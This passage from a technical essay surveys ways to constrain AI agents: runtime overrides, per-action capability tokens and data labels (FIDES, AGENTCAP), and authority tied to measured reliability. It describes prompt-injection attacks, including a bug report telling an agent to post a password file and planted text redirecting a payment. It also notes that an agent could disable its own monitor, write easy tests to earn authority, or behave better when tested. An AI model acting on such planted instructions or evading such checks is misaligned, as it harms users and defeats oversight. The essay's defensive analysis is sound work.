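Since 2014, the US Air Force has relied on an override called the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes over from the pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The pilot is the unverified controller in this case. Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they have lost consciousness, become disoriented or fixed their attention on a target. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

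*Point of Recovery*, Shapiro's article in an Air Force magazine, describes how the system predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash looks likely, it warns the pilot. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls into a climb at five times the force of gravity, and then returns control. In one case, a student passed out in a hard turn and fell from more than three miles up to below 4,400 feet. By Shapiro's account, the student was less than four seconds from death when the system recovered the aircraft.

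The designers required the system, in order of priority, to do no harm, not interfere with the pilot, and prevent collisions. That order favors a system that occasionally fails to prevent a crash over one that takes control during a low-level attack run. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, says on its page *Auto GCAS* that the pilot can override it. An advanced controller in Simplex cannot override a takeover.

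Before the Air Force installed Auto GCAS, its research laboratory recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 test flights without a failure. If those recoveries were a fair sample of real emergencies, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about 0.18%. But test flights are planned, and recoveries on the same flight are not fully independent, so the bound is less certain. Even so, the Air Force knows far more about how this maneuver performs than about what a particular pilot will do in the next ten seconds.

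The official count is 10 aircraft and 11 pilots saved since 2014, the latest in July 2020, according to Wetsig's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*, an article from the same laboratory. Lockheed Martin's total is 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The head of its Israeli division gave the same figures in December 2026 when she announced that Israel's F-16s would get the system, as reported in NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The US Navy also plans to install the system on two types of jet, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*.

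Counting saves requires judging whether the aircraft would have crashed otherwise. The EurAsian Times reports three incidents that the Air Force Safety Center considers saves, while Lockheed Martin accepts only one of them. The two organizations apparently worked from different data and different versions of the software.

The published totals also leave out flying hours, needless recoveries and crashes that the system failed to prevent, so no one can use them to calculate the system's error rate in service. The Air Force halted the program in the 1990s on the basis of accident data with a similar gap. Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician who reviewed the program in 2003, found that the study he received had no denominators. He added flying hours and concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too slowly or were incapacitated.

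Still, this is strong evidence that an override can work outside the laboratory. This override protects against one kind of accident, for which the engineers have an accurate map, a good model of the aircraft and a maneuver that almost always leads to safety.

### Two driving systems in one car

The chipmaker Nvidia offers a related design for passenger cars, with much less public evidence. Its driving software in the Mercedes-Benz CLA runs two systems side by side. Nvidia says an "end-to-end" AI system does the main driving, turning sensor data into driving decisions, while a "classical safety stack" of conventional software adds redundancy and limits.

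The two parts and their broad division of work are on record. In Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also lists a "policy and safety evaluator" among the components. The head of Mercedes-Benz calls the product "a very sophisticated level two system". A level 2 car can steer and control its speed, but a human driver must supervise it throughout and take over when necessary. The final safeguard is therefore a person whose attention may wander. The CLA has a five-star rating from Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing program, and Nvidia notes that the car's active safety features contributed to the rating.

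Nvidia's other statements are advertising, such as its promises of "fail-safe checks" and humanlike driving decisions, and its claim that the safety system "ensures" the car stays within defined limits. Nvidia does not explain what makes the conventional software intervene, whether anyone has proved that it can always recover, or how often it takes control. The Euro NCAP rating applies to the whole car and does not provide this information. Without knowing the switching rule and the set of recoverable states, an outsider can't tell whether the software is an override in Sha's sense or only gives advice that the car sometimes follows.

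### What software agents would need

In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) recommend Simplex for vehicles and robots that use large general-purpose AI models. They would let such a model influence the machine only while the assumptions behind its safety case hold. If the machine's sensors become too uncertain, for example, the override can restrict individual actions or transfer control altogether. They warn that a switching threshold estimated from tests is empirical evidence, not a formal guarantee.

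The verified overrides rely on physical fallbacks, such as emergency braking or hovering in place. An agent that issues refunds or edits code has no such physical fallback, so the argument for overrides may not apply to it. That argument requires a known safe state, a model that predicts what each action will do, and enough time to recover.

Some software agents do have a safe state. A coding agent can work on a copy of a project, which the developer can throw away. In the shop, the override could stop all refunds, and customers would wait until someone looked into the problem. But stopping is not always safe. An agent that halts halfway through moving customer records to a new server may leave some in each place, so that neither system works properly. The designers would have to write and test a procedure for undoing the move from any point where the agent might stop.

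Prediction can be easier for software than for a car, because an operator can test the agent's command on a copy of a database but can't copy a stretch of road. However, simulation can't reliably predict some effects outside the computer, such as how a customer will respond to an insulting email. An override also has to know the current state, which Phan and colleagues assume it can observe in full. That assumption fails for the shop whenever a payment request times out.

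Sha also requires that faults in the unverified software be unable to corrupt the verified parts, including the override. Robot designers can meet this requirement by putting those parts on a separate computer. An agent with shell access may be able to switch off its own monitor if both run on the same machine with the same permissions. Operators can prevent this by separating processes, as Provos and colleagues did for OpenSSH.

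Giving the override enough time to intervene is the hardest requirement to meet. A car has to pass through 30 m and 20 m before it is 12 m from an obstacle, so an override can detect the danger as it develops. Many software actions give no such warning. When an agent sends a confidential file, nothing has gone wrong until the file is sent, and then nobody can get it back.

One of Phan and colleagues' experiments has the same difficulty. They simulated an artificial pancreas, a device that gives insulin to people with diabetes. Too much insulin can lower blood sugar dangerously, and the device cannot raise it again. Its baseline controller can only turn off the pump, so the switching logic has to predict the effect of each dose before the patient receives it.

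The same applies to sending the confidential file. The last recoverable state is the one before the agent sends it, so the override has to check the action beforehand and be able to refuse it. An override therefore needs the same power over irreversible actions as the approving component in an advisory design, but it applies a different standard. It could allow a mistaken $60 refund because the shop can afford to lose $60, while the approving component would try to establish whether the customer was owed the money.

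Designers can sometimes create the time they need to catch mistakes. If the shop holds each refund for a day before paying it, it can reverse a mistake during that day. Limiting how fast the planner acts also helps. If the planner can issue 100 refunds of $60 an hour and staff take two hours to notice a problem, the shop could lose $12,000. If it can afford to lose no more than $3,000, it should limit the planner to 25 refunds an hour. This works because each refund does little damage. A rate limit wouldn't stop a planner from sending the whole customer database to a stranger, which takes only one action.

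## The case for authorizing each action separately

Even an override has to approve or refuse an irreversible action before it happens. Some security engineers would treat every consequential action this way. They think a program should get permission for one particular action at a time, rather than general permission to send, pay or delete, and that the decision should depend on what the action would do and where the information behind it came from. Nobody then needs to know how often the planner goes wrong, because a bad proposal has no effect unless something authorizes it.

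### The confused deputy

The standard example is an accident at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells the story with a few details changed. A compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can run, let users name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a system directory called SYSX, and the engineers had given it permission to write to any file there. The company kept its billing records in the same directory. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

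The compiler had followed its instructions. Its code was correct when the programmers wrote it and became dangerous only when the engineers added the permission, so an error-free record before then would not have revealed the danger. Hardy argued that the problem arose because the compiler had authority from two sources, the company and the user, and could not indicate which one it was using. That made it a *confused deputy*, a program that someone can trick into misusing its own permissions.

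Adding more rules didn't solve the problem. The compiler could not refuse all writes to SYSX, because some users might have a good reason to write there, and banning writes to the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors". The engineers then let programs choose which of two authorities to use, but some programs soon needed more than two.

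Hardy's answer was the *capability*, which here means an unforgeable token that permits one specific action on one specific resource, not a model's skill. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would give it another for the debugging file. Each capability both identifies a file and authorizes writing to it, so the compiler never handles file names. A user without a capability for the billing file therefore could not direct the compiler to write to it.

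An agent that reads customers' emails and can issue refunds is in the compiler's position, since it uses the shop's authority while reading text that strangers wrote. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examines three widely available agent toolkits: LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe's Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer limit which tools the model can call, but by default none checks whether the values in a particular call are authorized. In a demonstration with a simulated merchant, the model's output contained a request to change the merchant's payout account to an attacker's. The request named a real tool and a well-formed account number, so LangChain ran it. Mellafe Zuvic's checking program refused the same request because the account was not on the merchant's list of verified accounts.

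Limiting an agent's tools can protect better if the limits change during the task. Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, hide risky tools until a trusted step has authorized them. For example, the model cannot see the tool for sending email until the system has confirmed the recipient. They tested seven models with malicious instructions planted in emails and files. The models made the attacker's risky call in 25% of trials under a filter that ignored authorization, and in none under the new method. But the protection fails if an attacker can forge the confirmation, for instance if the text of an email can mark a recipient as confirmed. The method also does not check how the model uses a tool once it is visible.

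### Labels that follow the data

Checking the values in a call does not show whether an attacker influenced the decision to make it. FIDES, a planner that Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, tracks this influence by labeling data. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted depending on its source, and a confidentiality label lists who may read it.

Data derived from several sources inherits the strictest combination of their labels. A single untrusted source makes the result untrusted. For confidentiality, only people who may read every source may read the result. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and David may read another, the label for a summary of both is

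{Ana, Ben, Carla} ∩ {Ben, Carla, David} = {Ben, Carla}

Before each tool call, a policy engine checks the labels against the policy for that tool. Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. One permits a consequential action only if everything that influenced the decision is trusted. The other lets the agent send data only if every recipient is allowed to read it. A developer can require an action to satisfy both policies or just one of them. If either is enough, the agent can show confidential data to new readers as long as no untrusted text influenced the decision. This assumes that the user intended the disclosure.

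Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an attack on an agent that sorts bug reports for a software project. An attacker files a public report that ends with instructions to read a file of passwords and post its contents as a comment. If the model follows them, FIDES allows it to read the file but labels the contents private, and the conversation takes on that label. The tool for posting comments accepts only public data, so the policy engine blocks the comment or asks a person, without needing to recognize the attack.

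The same mechanism can make an agent useless. A complaint to the refund shop is untrusted because it comes from a stranger. Once the planner reads it, the whole conversation becomes untrusted, and a strict policy blocks every later refund.

FIDES reduces this problem by hiding data from the planner. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the conversation's, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can still have a tool forward the contents to the warehouse manager. The decision to send the message and the choice of recipient remain trusted, even though its contents are not.

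When a task requires reading the text, FIDES uses an isolated model that has no tools. The planner sends this model a question and the name of a variable, and the answer goes into a new variable. Planted instructions can still corrupt the answer, for example by making the isolated model return an empty summary, but they can't make it call a tool.

When the planner reads an answer, the conversation normally takes on the answer's label. Costa and colleagues allow an exception for answers in a restricted form. If the isolated model can reply only "true" or "false", the planner receives one bit, which is too little to carry an instruction, so a policy can let the planner act on it.

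Even a one-bit reply can determine what an agent does. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a workflow that asks a source whether a draft has approval for release outside the company. The answer determines whether confidential data leaves, so the system has to check whether the source has the authority to give that approval. The shop has a similar problem if it asks the isolated model whether a complaint reports a missing parcel. A dishonest customer can get a "true" without prompt injection, so the shop needs the courier's records as well.

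### Tasks a planner can do without reading

Hiding data from a planner limits what it can accomplish. To specify this limit, Costa and colleagues call a task *data-independent* if one sequence of tool calls, with one final response, would complete it whatever the data contain. They call all other tasks *data-dependent*.

"Send my three latest emails to a colleague" is data-independent, but "If one of my three latest emails asks for a meeting, add it to my calendar" is data-dependent, because the agent should call the calendar tool only if one of those emails asks for a meeting.

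A planner that never sees the data can reliably complete only tasks whose correct plan does not depend on that data. Suppose one mailbox contains a meeting request and another does not. In both cases the planner receives only the user's instruction and the name of a variable, so it cannot tell the mailboxes apart, and any plan it chooses is wrong for one of them. It might occasionally guess correctly, but a better model would not solve the problem, because the information is missing.

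Many tasks always need the same calls but also need something to read the text, such as summarizing three emails and sending the summary. The planner can give the reading to the isolated model and forward the answer unseen. The calendar task takes more steps:

1. The planner has a tool fetch the emails, which go into a variable.
2. It asks the isolated model whether they contain a meeting request, and allows only "true" or "false" as an answer.
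3. It opens the answer.
4. If the answer is "true", it has the isolated model extract the date, time and participants into another variable.
5. It passes that variable to the calendar tool.

An attacker who controls one of the emails can still cause a bogus calendar entry but cannot turn the request into an instruction to forward the mailbox, because the planner never reads the email.

### FIDES on a benchmark

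Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack settings, along with attacks that plant instructions in the data an agent reads. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic planner without protection. When FIDES hid data but did not enforce its policies, 21 succeeded, because the planner could still open untrusted variables and act on them. With the policies enforced, no attack succeeded against either planner. These counts exclude cases the team judged the benchmark had scored wrongly, such as a blocked call that was counted as a success.

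The policy check therefore provides the security on this benchmark, and hiding data makes the secured agent more useful. The results with o1, a stronger reasoning model, show this most clearly. The table gives the percentage of ordinary tasks each planner completed when nobody was attacking.

| Planner, using o1 | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policy checks | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 |
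| Basic, with policy checks | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 |

Averaged over the four settings, the policy checks cut the basic planner's completion rate from 84% to 44%, while FIDES reached 61% under the same checks. FIDES's lead was only 8 points with GPT-4o, compared with 16 with o1, partly because GPT-4o often confused the variables. Newer models would probably recover more of the loss.

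More than 40% of the banking and Slack tasks are data-dependent, and several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES deliberately blocks most of these tasks, because it cannot use its labels to tell a genuine instruction in an untrusted file from an attacker's.

The perfect security result is partly due to how the team labeled the data. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, but a company that installs such a system doesn't know in advance where attacks will arrive. Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers, as an experimental feature in May 2026. In that release, FIDES treats data from a tool without labels as trusted and public, so a developer who forgets to label incoming email gets no protection against instructions hidden in it.

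### Commands with unpredictable effects

A policy engine can check a payment before it happens because the request contains the amount and the recipient. It can't check a shell command in the same way, because the command may start other programs and access files that aren't named in it.

*FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) solves part of the problem by running the command first and deciding afterward whether to keep its changes. The command runs in an isolated environment, where its changes go to a temporary layer on top of the real files. A monitor records which files and websites the command reads. If the policy allows data from those sources to reach the changed files, FLOWSH applies the changes. If not, it asks the user to accept or reject them all together. A network request can't be undone, so FLOWSH checks each one before sending it.

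Authorizing each action separately also reduces interruptions. Kim and colleagues compared FLOWSH with a permissive sandbox, a restricted environment that required approval for any action it could not guarantee was safe. FLOWSH required approval 5.8 times less often per completed task on office work and 22.5 times less often on a benchmark of command-line tasks. However, its completion rates were 7.9 and 9.7 percentage points lower, respectively. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes how planners can also learn to choose steps that need no approval.

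### One payment under AGENTCAP

FIDES decides whether a call may go ahead, but it doesn't issue tokens like Hardy's. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) combines the two ideas. Its system stands between the agent and its tools, and each call needs its own short-lived capability.

Suppose a user tells a banking agent to pay a plumber $60 and gives the plumber's account number. Under the banking policy that Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao publish as an example, the payment would go as follows:

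1. The agent looks up the account balance, which requires a token of its own. The policy makes this a precondition for any payment.
2. The model proposes a call to the payment tool and declares a purpose, in this case paying a bill.
3. The policy engine checks seven conditions. The agent must not be suspended, the tool must be in the catalog, the recipient must come from a trusted source, and the declared purpose must be one that the policy allows. The agent's trust score must be at least 0.8, it must still hold a valid token for the balance lookup, and the new permission must not complete a forbidden combination with others it holds.
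4. If all seven conditions hold, the engine signs a token for this agent, session, action, resource and purpose. The token is good for one call and expires after 30 seconds.
5. The agent presents the token with its call. A separate gateway checks the signature, the expiry time, the remaining number of calls, and whether the token matches the agent and the request. It also checks that nobody has revoked the token.
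6. The gateway forwards the call, and the bank moves the money. Another payment would need another token.

Suppose that a description in the list of past transactions contains an instruction to pay a different account. The model may follow it and declare the same innocent purpose. But the new account number appears only in untrusted text, so the recipient check fails and the engine issues no token. The check depends on where a value came from. If the plumber's account number also appeared in an untrusted email, the payment could still go ahead because the user had supplied the number too.

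The declared purpose is weaker evidence because it comes from the model. It limits a token to one approved use but can't show that the model stated its purpose truthfully.

An agent can pass part of its authority to another agent, but only by narrowing it. The new token must have the same action and resource as the original. It may not allow more calls or last longer, and it must permit fewer further handovers. The example policy allows at most three handovers. Before accepting a delegated token, the gateway checks every link in the chain back to the policy engine.

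Zhou and Zhang point out a gap in limits of this kind. An agent with authority to buy one item might give two other agents permission to buy one each. If both did, the user would end up with two items even though each agent stayed within its limit. AGENTCAP's published condition does not by itself rule this out, because it compares each delegated token with its parent separately. Zhou and Zhang recommend a shared record in which an agent reserves the purchase before making it.

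Retries cause the same problem, because a fresh token issued after a payment request times out could authorize paying twice. Services often detect duplicates by giving every attempt at an operation the same identifier. This works badly when a planner responds to a timeout by rewording the request, splitting the payment or switching tools, because the new attempt may not carry the original identifier.

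### A trust score that drops quickly

AGENTCAP also keeps a trust score between 0 and 1 for each agent. Anomalies include every call that the policy engine refuses, along with completed calls that the surrounding system reports as abnormal. By default, the score starts at 0.8, and each anomaly removes 30% of it:

0.8 → 0.56 → 0.39 → 0.27

After the second anomaly, the agent loses its permissions to change anything. After the third, the score is below 0.3, and AGENTCAP revokes all its permissions and suspends it. An attacker who tries one call after another to find a gap in the policy would soon run out of attempts.

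Recovery is much slower. A normal outcome closes only 1% of the distance between the current score and 1. After one anomaly the score is 0.56, and n normal outcomes in a row bring it to

1 − 0.44 × 0.99ⁿ

The example policy requires a score of at least 0.8 for a payment, and an agent needs 79 normal outcomes to reach that score. One refused call can therefore stop an agent from making payments for a long time, even if the cause was an honest mistake. An attacker who cannot redirect a payment could still block legitimate ones by planting text that triggers a refusal.

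The score depends on the order of events as well as their number, and the designers chose the size of each step, so it is not an error rate. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tried 23 settings, and suspension came after 1 to 10 anomalies, depending on the setting. All settings allowed the legitimate request in each trial, but each trial had only one, so this is a very small test of how often the score would block useful work.

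### AGENTCAP in tests

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AGENTCAP on 949 attacks from AgentDojo and 1,054 from InjecAgent, another prompt injection benchmark. The last column shows how much the completion rate fell on tasks without an attack.

| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded without AGENTCAP | Attacks that succeeded with AGENTCAP | Loss on clean tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 3.1 points |
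| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 3.9 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% | 2.0 points |

The losses on clean tasks involve few tasks. AgentDojo has 97 clean tasks, so losses of 3.1 and 7.2 points correspond to three and seven tasks. The InjecAgent losses correspond to two tasks and one task out of 51. Each result comes from a single run, and differences this small could easily change in another run.

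Authorizing each action separately adds little delay. Issuing a token took a median of 0.067 milliseconds and verifying one took 0.080. Checking a chain of three delegations took about 0.15 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the time a language model takes to propose a call.

The AGENTCAP team wrote its policies from the descriptions of the tools and tasks, then froze them before the tests. That makes the results more convincing than if the team had adjusted the rules after seeing which attacks succeeded. But the team could read the ordinary tasks in advance, and few companies can list everything that users will ask of an agent. With GPT-4o, AGENTCAP completed 75% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 60% for a rival system in which a model writes the policies.

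None of the 949 attacks succeeded, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.3% on the attack success rate. Like the bounds for Parallax, this one does not cover attackers who adapt. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao leave tests against such attackers to future work.

The attacks that still worked with GPT-4o fell into three groups:

- Some only aimed to make the agent write a particular text, which a check on tool calls does not cover.
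- Some changed a value that the policy did not protect.
- Some delivered a protected value through a data field that the policy authors had not labeled.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao call the last two groups gaps in the policy, not failures of enforcement, but an operator would still have suffered a successful attack. Policies can also contradict themselves. Using their analysis software, the team found that their own customer-service policy made a tool for deleting customers impossible to use, because one rule required a permission that another rule excluded.

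### Mistakes within the permitted range

FIDES and AGENTCAP protect mainly against outsiders who manipulate an agent, and much less against the planner's own mistakes. AGENTCAP's example policy requires the recipient, but not the amount, to come from a trusted source. If the user asks the agent to pay the plumber $60 and the model enters $600, the call meets all seven conditions and gets a valid token. A limit on each payment, like the one in Mellafe Zuvic's checking program, would help, but a shop that sometimes pays $600 refunds can't set its limit at $60.

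Costa and colleagues acknowledge that models make mistakes even when all the data is trusted. In one of their tests, the user asked a banking agent to change the account's password if there was a suspicious transaction. The descriptions of the transactions were untrusted, so FIDES hid them from the planner. The planner saw one large amount, guessed that it was suspicious, and changed the password without looking at the description. The policy allowed the change because no untrusted text had influenced the decision. The benchmark counted the task as a success.

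Labels do catch some honest mistakes, because confidentiality rules apply whether or not anyone is attacking. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes an agent that answers a user's email. One message contains unpublished sales figures, and another is from a colleague who is curious about them but isn't allowed to see them yet. Neither message contains planted instructions, but if the agent drafts a reply to the colleague after reading both, the policy engine won't let it send the reply without asking first.

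Authorizing each action separately prevents a harmful result only if the policy forbids that result. *DelegateGuard* (2026) proves a related limit for capabilities: a system that ignores the content and quantity of data cannot prevent leaks to a destination that is both authorized and visible to outsiders. For example, an agent with permission to post on a public web page could post a secret there, by accident or on an attacker's orders.

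The planner's error rate still matters for honest mistakes. Suppose the shop requires a separate token for each refund and caps every refund at $60. No single mistake can then cost more than $60, but the cap does not limit the number of mistakes. The planner's 20 clean trials are compatible with as many as 1,400 mistakes a month, which at $60 each would cost the shop about $84,000.

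## The case for authority that follows measured reliability

Tokens and caps do not limit how many mistakes a planner makes, so some researchers would let measured reliability decide how much a component may do. Any component, including a planner, could gain authority through a good record and lose it if the record worsened or no longer reflected its working conditions. Unlike Parallax and the proposed rule, this approach grants authority by degree, so a planner with a short record might be allowed to issue a few refunds and one with a long record a thousand.

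### A budget for losses

The following rule is only an illustration, but it shows how such a system could work. Before a component may act, its operators check that

uses × upper bound on the error rate × loss per error ≤ budget

The left side is the worst expected loss, meaning the average loss if the true error rate were as high as the test results allow. Suppose each error costs $200 and the planner has made no errors in its trials:

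| Trials without an error | 95% upper bound | Worst expected loss over 1,000 uses | Uses allowed on a $200 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | about $28,000 | 7 |
| 300 | 0.99% | about $2,000 | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | about $200 | about 1,000 |

Authority can shrink in the same way. If the planner had made one error in its 3,000 trials, the bound would be 0.16% and the budget would cover only about 630 uses. The planner would need roughly 1,740 more trials without an error to get back to 1,000. AGENTCAP's trust score also falls after a single anomaly, but its designers chose the size of the drop, whereas here it follows from the length of the record. (Strictly, the 95% figure holds for a record that operators examine once, at a length they chose in advance. Operators who recalculate after every use need a more cautious formula.)

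Under this rule, being unreliable and being untested have the same effect, because both raise the upper bound on the error rate. The shop's refund tool has a bound of 1.2%, so if its errors also cost $200 each, its worst expected loss over 1,000 uses would be about $2,400. A planner with 300 clean trials would be allowed to do more than the tool, even though people know the tool's error rate far more precisely.

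The rule is much harder to satisfy when mistakes are expensive. If one error could cost $1 million, showing that 1,000 uses fit within the $200 budget would take about 15 million error-free trials. A planner could therefore qualify for authority over small refunds long before it qualified for authority over the customer database. Even then, the budget limits only the average loss, and an unlucky month could cost more. The rule also assumes that tests can measure a planner's error rate well enough, which is disputed.

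### Who produces the record

A component needs practice to build a record, and its mistakes during practice may do harm. *A Cognitive Framework for Delegation Between Error-Prone AI and Human Agents* (Fuchs, Passarella and Conti, 2022) avoided this problem by using a simulation. Two agents, one of them imitating a person, had to find their way through a grid of walls, and each was liable to take a wrong step on certain squares. A manager program chose which agent made each move. It trained on 20,000 games, in which wrong steps did no harm. Although it was given only the outcome of each game, it outperformed a manager that chose at random by up to 38% on some measures.

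The shop can get some of the same benefit by having the planner propose refunds for old complaints whose correct outcome is known. But it has to ask who controls the results. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, point out that an agent's own session often produces the tests and task histories that justify giving it more authority. A coding agent that writes its own tests could write easy ones.

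Their solution is a ceiling that no record can raise. The user sets it when granting authority. Below the ceiling, authority may shrink at any time but may grow only when the agent meets conditions that the grant specifies. At each point a monitor outside the agent's control allows only

active authority = proposed authority ∩ ceiling

The shop's owner might set the ceiling at $60 per refund. A good record could then raise the number of refunds the planner can issue in a day, if the grant allows it, but the planner could not issue a $600 refund without a new grant from the owner.

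Zhang and Zhang prove that no action can have an effect outside the ceiling if every action passes through the monitor, the monitor correctly identifies what each action could do, and authority handed to other agents stays within the ceiling. If the agent can produce the qualifying evidence itself, however, the ceiling is the only security guarantee. A good record may still reduce the losses the owner should expect from accidental errors. But an attacker who can fake the record can use all the authority the ceiling allows, so the owner should set the ceiling low enough that the shop could survive the misuse of all of it.

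A record also applies only to a particular agent doing a particular kind of work. In Zhang and Zhang's model, each grant lists the changes that leave it in force, such as a new entry in the agent's memory. Any other change suspends the grant, even if the next action is well below the ceiling. A new phase of the task can count as a change, as when a coding agent moves from editing files to publishing code. Its model and tools may be the same, but its mistakes now affect other people. The paper contains no experiments, so it doesn't show how often these suspensions would interrupt useful work.

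### Evidence that is valid but no longer applies

Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, describes a control system, ACCA for short, that adjusts an agent's authority as its circumstances change. The design separates two properties of evidence. Evidence is *valid* if it is still genuine and current, and *applicable* if present conditions match those it was collected under. It counts only if it is both:

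usable evidence = valid and applicable

Suppose the shop's planner handled 3,000 complaints without an error between February and May. Because of distribution shift, that record may not apply to the holiday rush in December. Under ACCA, the planner could then lose authority even though it hasn't changed or made a mistake, because nobody has good evidence about how it performs in December.

ACCA works out an agent's authority as follows:

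1. The *principal*, the person or organization that the agent works for, sets a ceiling.
2. The system discards any evidence that is invalid or does not apply to current conditions.
3. It determines which claims the remaining evidence supports, for example that the agent can trade safely without supervision.
4. A written policy converts those claims into specific permissions and limits, which may not exceed the ceiling.
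5. If the agent's authority has changed, the system increases a version number. It then refuses any action that it approved under an earlier number.

The last step matters when actions wait in a queue, because an order the system approved in a calm market might otherwise go through after a crash.

Shajari tested the design on an agent that trades shares through a simulated broker. The principal's ceiling was $30,000 an order, and the policy let the agent place live orders of up to $10,000 by itself. The evidence for allowing this came from normal market conditions. When the test switched to a kind of market that the evaluation had not covered, the evidence was still valid but no longer applied, and ACCA withdrew the agent's authority to trade. The agent could then only recommend orders of up to $1,000 for a simulated account, and a person had to approve them. Its model, tools and credentials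 stayed the same throughout. Once the market returned to normal, the agent got its $10,000 limit back.

In other tests, ACCA refused an outdated order before it reached the broker and correctly ignored a change to a dashboard's color theme. Shajari also gave two policies the same evidence about an unfamiliar market. The cautious policy ended live trading, while the other still allowed live orders of up to $5,000. Choosing how much authority to give an agent therefore requires both evidence and a decision about how much risk to accept. In the loss-budget rule, the owner makes that decision by setting the budget.

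These tests show that the software follows its rules in one setting. Shajari designed the system, the rules and the tests, and has applied for patents in the area. During the tests, ACCA received a signal that the market had changed. In a real crash, the agent would keep its $10,000 limit until a monitor detected and reported the change. The tests did not measure whether reducing the agent's authority prevents losses.

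The most important gap is that no test started an agent with little authority and let it earn more. The agent only recovered authority it had already held, although gradual promotion distinguishes this approach from a system that only revokes permissions. Shajari proposes such a path, starting with simulated trading, but warns that success there is weak evidence that an agent can handle the difficulties of a live market, such as orders that are only partly filled or that move the price. An agent that can tell when people are testing it might also behave better in tests than in use. Its record could then be valid and applicable but still misleading, and ACCA has no check for this.

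### Performance before correction

An agent's record can also look too good because someone else has been fixing its mistakes. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, distinguishes an agent's raw success rate from the success rate after a reviewer has corrected its work. If the reviewer catches and fixes a share c of the errors, then

corrected rate = raw rate + (1 − raw rate) × c

In Azevedo's main example, the agent is right 66.7% of the time and the reviewer fixes 70% of its errors, so the accuracy after review is 0.667 + 0.333 × 0.7 = 0.90. If that agent were the shop's planner, the owner might see that 90% of refunds were correct, remove the reviewer as unnecessary, and then find that a third of the refunds are wrong.

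This effect, which Azevedo calls *masking*, also hides decline. If the planner's raw rate fell from 66.7% to 55%, the corrected rate would fall only from 90% to 86.5%, which the owner could easily mistake for a temporary dip. In Azevedo's simulations, a policy that relied on corrected results gave agents 36% too much authority. Azevedo therefore bases authority on raw performance.

Raw performance is harder to measure, because many businesses record only the final result. Azevedo suggests logging each output before and after review, or running the agent separately on a sample of cases without using its answers. Either method requires someone to know the right answer. If the planner approves a false claim and the reviewer misses it, the logs from before and after review will probably both record a success.

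The tests of this theory use simulations built on its own assumptions, along with one reconstructed software project, so they are weak evidence about real workplaces. The argument about masking is mostly arithmetic and hardly depends on them. Azevedo's formula for dividing up work is less convincing. It gives agents the largest share of the tasks they get right about 75% of the time, and a smaller share of those they almost always get right, because reviewers find few errors there. An owner deciding what a planner may do without supervision would want to give it the larger share of the tasks it almost always gets right.

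Performance after the reviewer's corrections is still the right measure of a planner and reviewer that will keep working together. Whoever deploys them must then decide which cases the reviewer needs to see.

### Asking a person when more than one option remains

A planner with a mediocre record may handle most cases well and go wrong mainly when an instruction is ambiguous. If it could tell which cases were clear, it could act alone on those and ask for help with the rest. A language model's stated confidence is a poor guide by itself, because models often express high confidence in wrong answers. *Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that turns these confidence scores into a guarantee by checking them against past cases.

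Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied it to robots that follow spoken or written instructions. In one example, a person tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. Their system, KnowNo, first has to be calibrated:

1. The team collects 400 example situations. In each, a language model suggests four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
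2. The model gives each option a probability.
3. A person marks the correct option.
4. The software sets a threshold that the correct option's probability reached in the desired share of the examples. In the basic method, a target of 85% requires 341 of the 400.

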